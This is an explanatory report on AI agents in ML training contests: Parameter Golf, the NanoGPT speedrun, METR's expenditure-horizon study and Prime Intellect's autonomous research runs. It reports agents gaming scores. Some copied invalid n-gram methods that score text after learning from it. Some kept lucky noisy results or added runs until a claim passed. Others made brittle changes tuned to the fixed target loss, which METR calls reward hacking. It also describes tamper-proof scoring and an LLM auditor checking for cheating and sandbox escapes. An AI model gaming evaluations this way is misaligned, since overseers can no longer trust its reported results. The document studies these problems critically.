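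Training on test text is normally cheating, but it is legitimate here because BPB measures how well a model compresses text, and a real compressor could use this procedure. A sender compresses a text using the model's predictions, and a receiver with the same model unpacks it. After unpacking the first passage, the receiver can make the same adjustment as the sender, so they have identical models for the second. If the sender adjusts the model to the second passage before sending it, the receiver can't do the same, because that passage hasn't arrived.

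Reversing the order gives the model credit for information it did not have. For example, the model might give a rare surname that appears in two passages a probability of 0.01 before adapting and 0.5 afterwards.

| Order for each passage | First appearance | Second appearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, then adapt | 6.6 bits | 1 bit | 7.6 bits |
| Adapt, then score | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

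*Return to the Competition*, a participant's field report from April, shows how large this effect can be. The entrant used a method called SLOT, which froze the trained model and fitted a small set of extra numbers to each window of text. Fitting them to the same 96 tokens that the test then scored produced 0.7406 BPB. The legitimate version, which fitted them only to earlier text, produced 1.1775. The field report calls this an improvement, but it is worse than the baseline score of 1.1602 without SLOT.

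The contest had opened without a complete set of rules for such methods. Participants worked out four conditions while it was running:

1. A prediction may depend only on the text before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.
3. The program must score a passage before learning from it.
4. The program must score each token exactly once.

### Cheaper entry and many small variations

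According to OpenAI, the vast majority of entrants mentioned using agents. It reports that agents helped people set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and test ideas that might otherwise have seemed too slow or uncertain to try. Agents were especially helpful in a separate track for unusual designs, where half of the leaderboard entries beat the baseline and the best reached 1.12. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a coding agent, Codex, but it was also open about the problems.

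Many submissions made only a small change to a leading entry. This spread good ideas quickly but made it harder to find new ones. Even so, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found 222 different combinations of the twelve most common techniques among the 429 strong entries, and no combination appeared in more than 6 per cent of them.

So much borrowing makes credit difficult to assign. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* traces which entries built on which and finds that the order of records is a poor guide to this. The record that scored 1.0734, for example, was based on an entry other than the 1.0798 record and included work from two more. Even OpenAI describes one early record as a combination of two earlier entries and "likely" a third. It credits its favourite entries to GitHub accounts, which doesn't show whether a person or an agent had the idea.

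### How invalid methods spread

OpenAI also found that agents sometimes copied and built on other entries that broke the rules and got unusually good scores. The clearest examples involve n-grams, short runs of tokens or bytes. A program can count what followed each run earlier in the text and use those counts to predict repeated names and phrases. The table of counts takes almost no space in the file because the program builds it during the test.

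On 26 March, aamodbhatt (2026) claimed 0.118 BPB in *Record*. The program went through the text, built an n-gram table and then went back to rescore the early parts. Without the table, the model scored 1.159. An organiser closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had already learned from.

Before that ruling, the method had been labelled "likely legal" in another entrant's project log and given priority over improvements to the model's architecture. The log entry links to a Claude Code session, and n-gram results as low as 0.0274 were added to the log a day later. A third entrant's log, which lists Claude as co-author, records that by 29 March the organiser had closed all the project's targets of this kind. The project switched to copying accepted entries. These logs fit OpenAI's description, although they don't show whether the people or their agents chose the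 direction.

Some of the claimed scores were absurd. The site *learn parameter golf*, which tracked 1,614 entries, ranked two entries that claimed 0.0165 bits per byte among its best. A score that low would mean compressing a 1,000-byte passage into about two bytes.

The reported scores for another group of entries were 0.90 to 1.014. These entries combined a language model with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. The language model predicts whole tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. They gave each byte of a two-byte token the square root of the token's probability. Suppose two such tokens begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, while the one-byte token "b" has a probability of 0.5. The probability that the first byte is "a" is then √0.25 + √0.25 = 1, and the probability that it is "b" is 0.5, so the total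 is 1.5 when it should be 1.

leon2k2k2k, in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, tested what happened when the probabilities added up correctly. The language model alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D appeared to improve this to 1.032, but with valid probabilities the score worsened to 1.121. One of the invalid entries was leon2k2k2k's own.

This result weakens one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's main conclusions. They found that a form of n-gram prediction kept an advantage of 0.080 BPB among strong entries, more than any other technique. But only 61 of the scores they collected were officially verified, and they excluded only scores below 0.9, so invalid entries just above that limit could still count as strong. A valid n-gram method remained in the final record, but it contributed much less than the early claims suggested.

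The last leak looked far less suspicious. Near the deadline, several entries reported scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. Many entrants had copied a data-preparation script that set aside only 10,000 of the 50,000 test documents, so their models had trained on the other 80 per cent. Someone had fixed the error eight days earlier, but it returned the same day. Most of the affected entrants did not know about it, and it improved scores by only about 1 per cent, far too little for a cut-off at 0.9 to catch.

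### Sorting and reproducing the entries

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days and could not inspect them all by hand, so it built a triage bot on Codex to monitor new entries and flag them for human review. OpenAI has not published the bot's error rate, so it is unclear how many invalid entries the bot missed or how many good ones it delayed. The entrant in *Return to the Competition* complained that by 27 March the official leaderboard had not changed since 19 March.

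The entrant notapplica and a coding agent ran a bulletin that explained the leading methods. Participants also built review tools that helped beginners check whether their entries followed the rules.

OpenAI judged and reran every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each had beaten the record at the time it was submitted. Rerunning an entry can expose a false claim or a lucky seed, but a faulty test gives the same wrong answer each time, so someone still had to read the code. The three seeds in aamodbhatt's invalid entry, for instance, agreed to within 0.0001 BPB.

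Small differences between records may also be due to chance. aamodbhatt's three runs without the n-gram table ranged from 1.1588 to 1.1603, a wider gap than the one between the last two records. If other models varied as much, chance could have decided the order of those two records. It could not explain the whole fall from the baseline, which was more than 100 times as large as the range across the three runs.

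### One entrant's experiments

*Return to the Competition* covers a few days of work in early April by an independent consultant who used AI systems to study other entries and review code. After doubts arose about whether SLOT was legal, the consultant tried to improve the model in other ways.

| Change | BPB | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SLOT fitted only to earlier text | 1.1775 | 0.017 worse |
| Two narrow feedforward layers instead of one wide layer | 1.2615 | 0.139 worse |
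| Continual adjustment of token frequencies during the test | 1.333 | 0.211 worse |
| GPTQ code from an accepted record | About 1.117 | 0.003 better |

Based on the research papers behind the new ideas, the consultant had expected gains of 0.003 to 0.015. The borrowed GPTQ code worked immediately, which helps explain why so many entrants preferred to modify a leading entry. The failures are weaker evidence about the ideas themselves. For example, the token-frequency method needs to process windows one after another, but the consultant's program processed 32 at a time.

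Seven AI models reviewed the consultant's code and agreed on three bugs. The consultant fixed them, and the score worsened from 0.9462 to 0.9480. The field report concludes that all seven were wrong, but this test cannot show that. The score came from the version of SLOT that learned from the answers, and one of the supposed bugs was in code that never ran, so fixing it could not have affected the score. Fixing a real bug can also worsen a score if the bug happened to improve it.

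Hardware mattered more than most of these changes. One rented machine took 216 milliseconds per training step, and another with the same type of GPU took 91, so the second could process 2.4 times as much text in ten minutes. Each machine cost $21.52 an hour. Runpod, the contest's computing sponsor, gave credits starting at $25, which is about what it would cost at that price to train and test with three seeds for the full time allowed.

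Such costs encourage people to skip experiments or replace them with cheaper ones. Another participant's log, *parameter golf experimentations*, lists two ablations that were never run. *Active Research Campaign* describes a group of agents that studied 25 leading entries and ranked 32 ideas. Two of its ideas for saving space worked with a substitute compression program but not with the one the entry would use.

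### Agents alone, and the missing comparison

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to agents without a person choosing the experiments. Ten agents, each responsible for an area such as quantization or the optimizer, started from a public record of 1.0810. In 900 trials they found 36 valid improvements and lowered the score to 1.0722. Ning and colleagues also compared several arrangements after 200 trials.

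| Arrangement | Best BPB | Valid improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten general agents | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One general agent | 1.0754 | 14 |
| No access to earlier results | 1.0774 | 3 |

Access to earlier results more than doubled the gain, from 0.0036 to 0.0079. The evidence that specialists help is weaker, because each arrangement was tested in only one search and the differences among the first three are small. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the agents mostly combined known techniques.

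The contest's entrants eventually reached 1.0565, but they had more time than agents working alone, ran many more separate searches and had a steady supply of new public ideas. Their score therefore doesn't show that people with agents are better than agents alone. The contest also doesn't show how much agents helped, because it had no comparison group that worked without them. The few entrants who didn't mention agents can't serve as one, since they chose how to work and may have used agents without saying so. A fair test would give two similar groups the same computing time and let only one use agents. OpenAI had also arranged $1 million in sponsored computing, so free GPUs may explain the high turnout just as well as agents do.

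## April to July 2026: agents against the human record on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun offers something close to a comparison group that worked without agents, which Parameter Golf lacked. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least time. They had worked on it for more than a year before the record list credited an agent. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR used this history to judge what agents had contributed and, in July, to compare the costs of agent and human improvements.

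### The rules of the race

Entrants train a model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out FineWeb text is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. His training run took 45 minutes.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from early 2025, lists three rules. Entrants may not change the training text, the test text or how either is tokenized. They may not use extra compiler settings. They must also submit enough runs to show that the recipe reaches the target on average. If it did not, results that good must have less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring. A keep-or-discard loop that trusts a single run would not meet this third rule. Entrants may change anything else, from the architecture to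 the GPU code.

The organisers wrote the compiler rule after record 21. One setting saved about three seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of preparation, which wasn't timed. The organisers were also strict about the tokenizer. In January 2025, when the record was just under three minutes, an entrant finished in 2.77 minutes by using a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size. The organisers called the run very interesting but left it out of the record list.

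Run times on two machines with the same GPUs can differ by more than the improvement that sets a new record. METR gives an example from 2026, when the record was 86.10 seconds. The next contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the record program and 86.22 to run the contributor's improved version. The maintainer subtracted the difference, 0.52 seconds, from the old record and entered 85.58. If the maintainer had compared 86.22 directly with 86.10, a real improvement would have been rejected.

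### How the time fell

The largest early savings came from updating an old program. Record 12 came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing efficient kinds of attention, which cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Record 7 came from just installing a newer version of PyTorch.

Record 3 introduced a new optimizer, Muon. An optimizer computes a grid of changes for each grid of weights, and those changes can be much larger in some directions than in others. Muon makes them roughly equal. In matrix terms, any grid of changes can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the size of the change in each direction, and Muon replaces it with UVᵀ. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 2 per cent to the running time. With Muon, the model needs about a third less text to learn as much.

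Progress stalled near three minutes in early 2025 and resumed in July, and the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the effect of 16 changes from that period. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about nine. No single change saved more than four seconds.

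Some of the speedrun's tricks have worked on larger models. When the organisers scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's own version. Muon later helped to train two very large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. According to Willison (2026), Karpathy said in January 2026 that many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun. Critics say that the tricks will not work on larger models, and the organisers concede this for some of them, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

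### The 2025 test of reproducing records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat what people had already done. Each of their 19 tasks starts from one record's program and asks the agent to match the next record. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

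Take the step from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. An agent that reached 6.2 minutes would recover 1.0 ÷ 2.17, or 46 per cent.

In some runs the agent received hints: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a prose description, a short paper about the change, or a combination. Four models made 6,840 runs, each limited to 20 attempts. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 per cent with pseudocode and, in the best arrangement, 46 per cent with all three hints.

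The models often failed even when they were given the answer. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced broken code. FlexAttention may not have been in the models' training data, so Zhao and colleagues added its documentation to the task based on record 12. With it, o3-mini's share fell from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

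In the hardest version, o3-mini had to work towards each record from its own earlier program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speedup, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 per cent of the second when it started from the human program. Small faults in its own code evidently made the next change much harder, and researchers normally build on their own code.

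Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these percentages are out of date. Repeating the test with new models would also be a problem because the old records are now in their training data. When METR started some later runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, "Let me apply known speedrun improvements." METR did not use those runs as evidence.

### Four records with an agent's name on them

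For METR's April note, a researcher went through every accepted change with Claude Code's help and rated how non-obvious each idea was. The time savings in this table come from the record list and later interviews with contributors.

| Rating | Example | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Muon (record 3) | 21% |
| Deep | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention (record 58) | 3.1% |
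| Moderate | Batch size that grows in three phases (record 46) | 2.0% |
| Shallow | Newer version of PyTorch (record 7) | 8% |

Deeper ideas do not necessarily save more time than shallow ones. Training became 31 times faster overall, and shallow and moderate changes together accounted for a factor of about 21. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

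METR also sorted the changes by origin. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun by 1.6. Muon alone contributed about 1.26 of that last factor, but it was far more valuable outside the contest, which is a reason not to judge an idea only by the seconds it saved. Invented ideas became more common as the easy imports ran out, rising from one of the first 20 records (Muon) to a third of the later ones.

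The official list credits four records to agents, each with a human co-contributor:

- Hiverge (record 32) improved how the GPUs share the work and added adjustable gates to connections that skip layers.
- Locus, from the company Intology (record 60), merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster (record 69) made a kernel read and write memory more efficiently.
- Station (record 72) raised the lowest learning rate in the schedule and began training on shorter sequences.

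These are specialised research systems, unlike the general coding agents in most of the other experiments. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. The lack of inventions could easily be chance, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20 per cent of the time. The list doesn't show how much a person directed each agent, how much computing it used, or how many attempts failed first.

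Station's most interesting contribution was finding that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for how far back attention looks, a bug people had missed for months. Karpathy's agent had found a similar oversight in nanochat, the missing attention multiplier. Agents seem to be good at finding such oversights, perhaps because they will reread a familiar program as carefully as a new one.

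### What one per cent costs a person

To compare agents with people, METR first needed a price for human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records.

| Record | Speedup | Hours spent | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

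Most of the time went into ideas that failed. For record 34, a contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding anything promising, then spent three to five hours tuning the result. Record 43 was a one-line change taken from an existing paper.

METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The estimates came to about 10 hours per 1 per cent, but they were too low for the six records whose hours were known, so METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The uncertainty in the correction alone gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900.

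METR says that it probably underestimates human effort. Its estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some records, and the roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, which more than doubles the average of 24 hours in the table.

The price of a further 1 per cent improvement has been surprisingly stable since January 2025. In a standard economic model of research, the effort needed for each such improvement grows in proportion to *A*^β, where *A* is the speed already achieved. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the price. Training has become about twice as fast since January 2025 with no clear rise in price, so β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Before record 19, when contributors were mostly importing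 known techniques, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200.

### Where the two lines cross

METR calls its measure the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

Suppose an agent finds several easy improvements and then slows down, while people keep gaining 1 per cent for every $2,500. The agent's gains are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

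| Total spent | Agent's speedup | Human speedup |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $1,500 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| $3,500 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,500. At $500 it achieves four times as much as a person, but at $10,000 it achieves less than half as much. RE-Bench showed the same pattern in 2024, with agents ahead at two hours and people ahead at 32 hours.

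The agent's efficiency at $500 does not carry over to 20 runs at $500 each. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only the low branches, and a second agent of the same height finds them already bare. People can reach higher, so their progress depends less on what the agents have taken. An agent will therefore look worse on any program that other agents have already improved, which was partly true of the speedrun by 2026.

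The crossing exists only if agents' progress slows sooner than people's. If an agent kept gaining at least 1 per cent for every $2,500 spent, it would have no expenditure horizon, and a company would have no financial reason to use people for this work.

### Six runs from record 78

METR gave each of six agents the program from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds, and up to $10,000 to spend on the language model and GPUs over five days. An agent could use four machines with eight H100s each. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight runs.

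METR had seen agents try to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so it protected the parts that produced the score. A separate program controlled the clock and checked that the model was untrained when timing began. It also calculated the loss from the model's raw predictions, so an agent could not simply claim a low loss.

METR then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared because these agents had kept the luckiest of many noisy results, as a keep-or-discard loop tends to do. GPT-5.5 still showed a speedup of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none identified any, so their improvements were probably not memorised from human ones.

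A speedup of 1 to 1.5 per cent equals the gain from one or two typical human records, which is a real contribution to a program that dozens of people had spent almost two years improving. But if Opus 4.8 used its whole budget, each 1 per cent cost about $6,700, well over twice the estimated cost for humans.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR admits that its harness was probably wasteful, but cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. Because 1.5 per cent of human progress costs $3,750, Opus 4.8's horizon could not have exceeded that amount unless the agent had used the savings to find something new.

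### What the maintainer would accept

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review ten changes, five from each of the two best agents. The maintainer would have accepted seven, and called three good optimizations, two from GPT-5.5 and one from Opus 4.8. The speedups here are the agents' own measurements, before METR's retests.

| Agent | Change | Speedup | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with a larger share on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
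| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention range in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Keep training past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's recent weights | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of text | 0.4% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the feedforward layers just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |

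The maintainer called the faster text loading the "coolest one" of the batch. GPT-5.5 found it by studying its logs to see how long each training step took, much as a human engineer would.

The two brittle changes exploit the speedrun's fixed target loss of 3.28. A recipe with a fixed number of steps needs a small margin, because its runs must reach 3.28 on average. A program that monitors the loss and stops as soon as it reaches 3.28 can trim that margin without the model learning any faster. GPT-5.5's change stops updating the feedforward layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target, because the run will end before the missing updates matter. Neither change would help someone training a model to be as good as possible, since they wouldn't stop at a set loss.

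METR treats these changes as a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was less critical, and thought that freezing parts of a model late in training was a reasonable technique that the agent had fitted too closely to one number. Both views are compatible with rejecting the changes. The changes broke no rule and did shorten the measured time, so, as in Parameter Golf, only someone who read the code could catch them.

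Without the rejected changes, Opus 4.8's retested speedup falls from about 1.5 per cent to a little under 1 per cent, and GPT-5.5's falls from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This agrees with METR's estimate that 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's were mergeable, compared with 70 per cent of ideas. The headline horizons are too long because they include the brittle gains.

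The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by recombining a few settings. Human entries more often change the architecture or how the system runs, although the maintainer's standard for a worthwhile change may have fallen as large savings became rare.

### How far to trust the horizon

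The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress. METR recalculated them with a lower and a higher price.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the price tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be steadier than the dollar amount. Dividing each of Opus 4.8's horizons by its price gives speedups of 0.12, 1.32 and 1.44 per cent, so the argument holds for the two higher prices but not for the lowest. The ranking of the two agents also changes at $1,000. Opus 4.8's longest horizon, $14,400, is more than any agent could spend, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing else after its budget ran out.

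Each model had only one long run, which is too little evidence to rank Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5. The gap between these two and the agents that made no progress is more convincing, because it remained after the retests.

METR lists several other limitations. The measure works best where progress comes in small, regular steps, as it has in the speedrun, and would be hard to apply in a field where breakthroughs are months apart. It will overstate a model's ability if the developer has already trained the model on the same problem, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it trains its models on NanoGPT. Much of AI research also has no single agreed number to improve.

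The runs tested agents working alone, but most researchers use agents as assistants. A person who knew when to hand over a problem might do better than either one alone. METR notes that the combination can also do worse than a person without AI, and that only an experiment comparing researchers with and without agents would show which happens. METR's conclusion that agents have had little effect on the speedrun therefore covers only autonomous work, not any help that agents gave human contributors.

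The conclusion also rests on tests of models that were soon out of date. The Decoder's article *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8.

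## August 2026: 153 long runs compare 18 models as experimenters

In July, METR gave each model one long run, which was not enough to rank them. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, compares 18 models over 153 runs on a related contest called the optimizer speedrun. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the human record, while the weakest model that posted a score closed 7.2 per cent. Nearly all the models tried the same ideas, but the strong ones ran and interpreted their experiments more carefully.

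The study's lead author explained its motive in a July talk, *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026). AI companies say that models will soon train better models without human help, but no independent public test showed how close models were to doing this.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

The optimizer speedrun uses the same model size and target loss (3.28) as the main speedrun. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values, and related settings such as the learning-rate schedule. The score is the number of training steps, so it doesn't depend on machine speed or need the timing corrections used in the main speedrun. The drawback is that the score doesn't include the time each step takes. An optimizer that halved the number of steps but tripled the time per step would win this contest but lose the main speedrun, because training would take 50% longer.

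The agents started from a well-tuned version of Muon. The contest's leaderboard lists it at 3,250 steps, but it needs 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. The human record was a claim of 2,600 steps that the organisers had not yet accepted. Fable 5 got down to 2,726:

share of gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 = 81.7%

This may slightly understate what Fable 5 did, because the two ends of the scale come from different tests. If the human recipe also needed 40 extra steps to pass the company's test, the gap would be 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 86.8 per cent of it. The term "human record" is also imprecise, because the company's own agents briefly held the record in May and their recipes were public, so later entrants could build on them.

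Each agent had a machine with eight H200 GPUs, and the longest run lasted 8.7 days. Training the model once takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to Bakouch. Each agent received a rulebook and one message, which told it never to stop or ask for input and to keep beating its best result. The agents knew that a better method existed, but not what the method was. They had no internet access, because agents in earlier experiments had struggled to find new ideas and may have focused too much on other people's entries.

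### The record test and the abuses behind it

Those earlier experiments took place over two weeks in the spring. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex, both with internet access, made about 10,000 training runs on the company's idle machines. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, reached 2,930 steps, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, reached 2,950. Both beat the human record of 2,990 at the time. But people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress and sometimes because an agent had broken the contest's rules or needed a restart. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions, and spent about 22 hours of its first session idle.

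Codex sometimes killed training runs before the learning rate had come down. The loss usually falls quickly as the rate drops at the end of a run, so a recipe that keeps the rate high for longer can look worse halfway through and still finish ahead. Agents that stop runs early will reject such recipes, which included several of the best in August.

Models had also abused the freedom to choose how many runs to base a claim on. An agent with that freedom can keep adding runs until the average passes the test by luck.

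In August, an agent could claim a record only by running a script that trained its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds it could not change. The script saved the exact code and all eight losses. A program that the agent could not edit accepted the claim if the mean loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below 3.28. With that margin, a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 should have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Odds that low require a margin of about 3.1 standard errors. The standard error of an eight-run mean is the seed noise divided by √8, so these figures imply seed noise of about 0.0013.

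The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a single claim, so an agent that submitted 50 different recipes, all just short of the target, would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting one accepted. But that kind of luck cannot explain an improvement of 564 steps.

A separate language model audited every run each hour. After hundreds of reports with no cheating or sandbox escapes, Prime Intellect turned the auditor off and checked the results itself.

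### The spread between models

This table gives a selection of the scores from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the study's leaderboard.

| Model | Harness | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | not listed | 3.6 |
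| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 213 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok CLI | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 399 | 2.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Pi | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 194 | 1.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Pi | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 489 | 3.7 |
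| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Kimi Code | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 187 | 1.6 |

The number of experiments a model ran explains little of the spread in results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most and closed about a third of the gap, while Opus 5 closed more than half with fewer than a third as many experiments. Muse Spark 1.1 ran 489 experiments over nearly four days and gained only 58 steps.

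### Measuring the noise

The rulebook gave the agents an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too large. An agent that trusted it would dismiss some real improvements or run more experiments than necessary to confirm them. The agent measured the noise itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and Prime Intellect found that these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the loss changes slightly even when the same recipe is rerun on the same seed, which the rulebook had deliberately left out. This happens because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding. This rerun noise is much smaller than seed noise, so an agent can detect smaller differences by testing two recipes on one seed. If rerun noise were a quarter of seed noise, a comparison on different seeds would need 16 times as many runs to be equally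 precise. Using one seed assumes that a lucky seed helps both recipes equally, which is more plausible for a small change of setting than for a new optimizer.

Several models rebuilt their whole screening procedure around shared seeds. In another run, the published code shows that the agent used the eight-run script to try four values of weight decay, with two runs for each value. If every run in the script has its own seed, no two values shared a seed, and every comparison between values included the full seed noise, which the models using shared seeds avoided.

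A record attempt takes eight training runs, or at least two hours, so an agent has to choose which ideas to test in full. The stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models gave up on whole families of methods after one seed and discarded gains that were too small to pass the test alone. For example, if a recipe averages exactly 3.28 and three separate changes would each lower the loss by 0.0005, no single change is enough for a record, but together they bring the average to 3.2785, just under the limit.

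### Going back over old results

A failed experiment shows only that a change did not help the recipe it was tested on. Opus 5 had tuned β2, one of the optimizer's memory settings, without success. After other parts of its recipe had changed, it tried similar tuning again and set a new record. Zarechnev had drawn the same conclusion from the adding models.

When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but better together. One late retest accounted for 31 steps, or 4.5 per cent of the whole gap. A loop that strictly kept or discarded each change on its own result would have missed such pairs.

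After adding something to the recipe, strong models also ran ablations on the older components and removed any that no longer helped. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them useless. Another agent automated its ablations with a function that disabled one part of the optimizer for one group of weights at a time in its 3,100-step record program.

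The agents in the spring used only about 5 per cent of their runs for pruning, although one thorough round on Claude Code's best recipe gained about 20 steps by removing harmful components.

### A bug or a bad idea

Weaker models often took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Scaling bugs in its own code twice led Grok 4.5 to give up row normalisation, which evens out update sizes across the rows of a weight matrix.

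Kimi K3 was more careful with SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradient into more convenient axes before scaling it. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. K3's first attempt ended at a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. K3 then reproduced the failure on a toy problem it had built with a known answer. After 400 steps, SOAP still had 79 per cent of its starting error, while plain gradient descent had less than 1 per cent. SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they barely reduced the error.

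The fault was that K3's code, when changing axes, rotated SOAP's running average of squared gradients as if it were an ordinary gradient. For example, a quarter turn changes the gradient (3, 4), whose squares are (9, 16), to (−4, 3), whose squares are (16, 9). Applying the same turn to the squares gives (−16, 9), which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. K3 rebuilt the average in the new axes, and the loss fell to 3.571. This was still far worse than Muon's, so K3 dropped SOAP.

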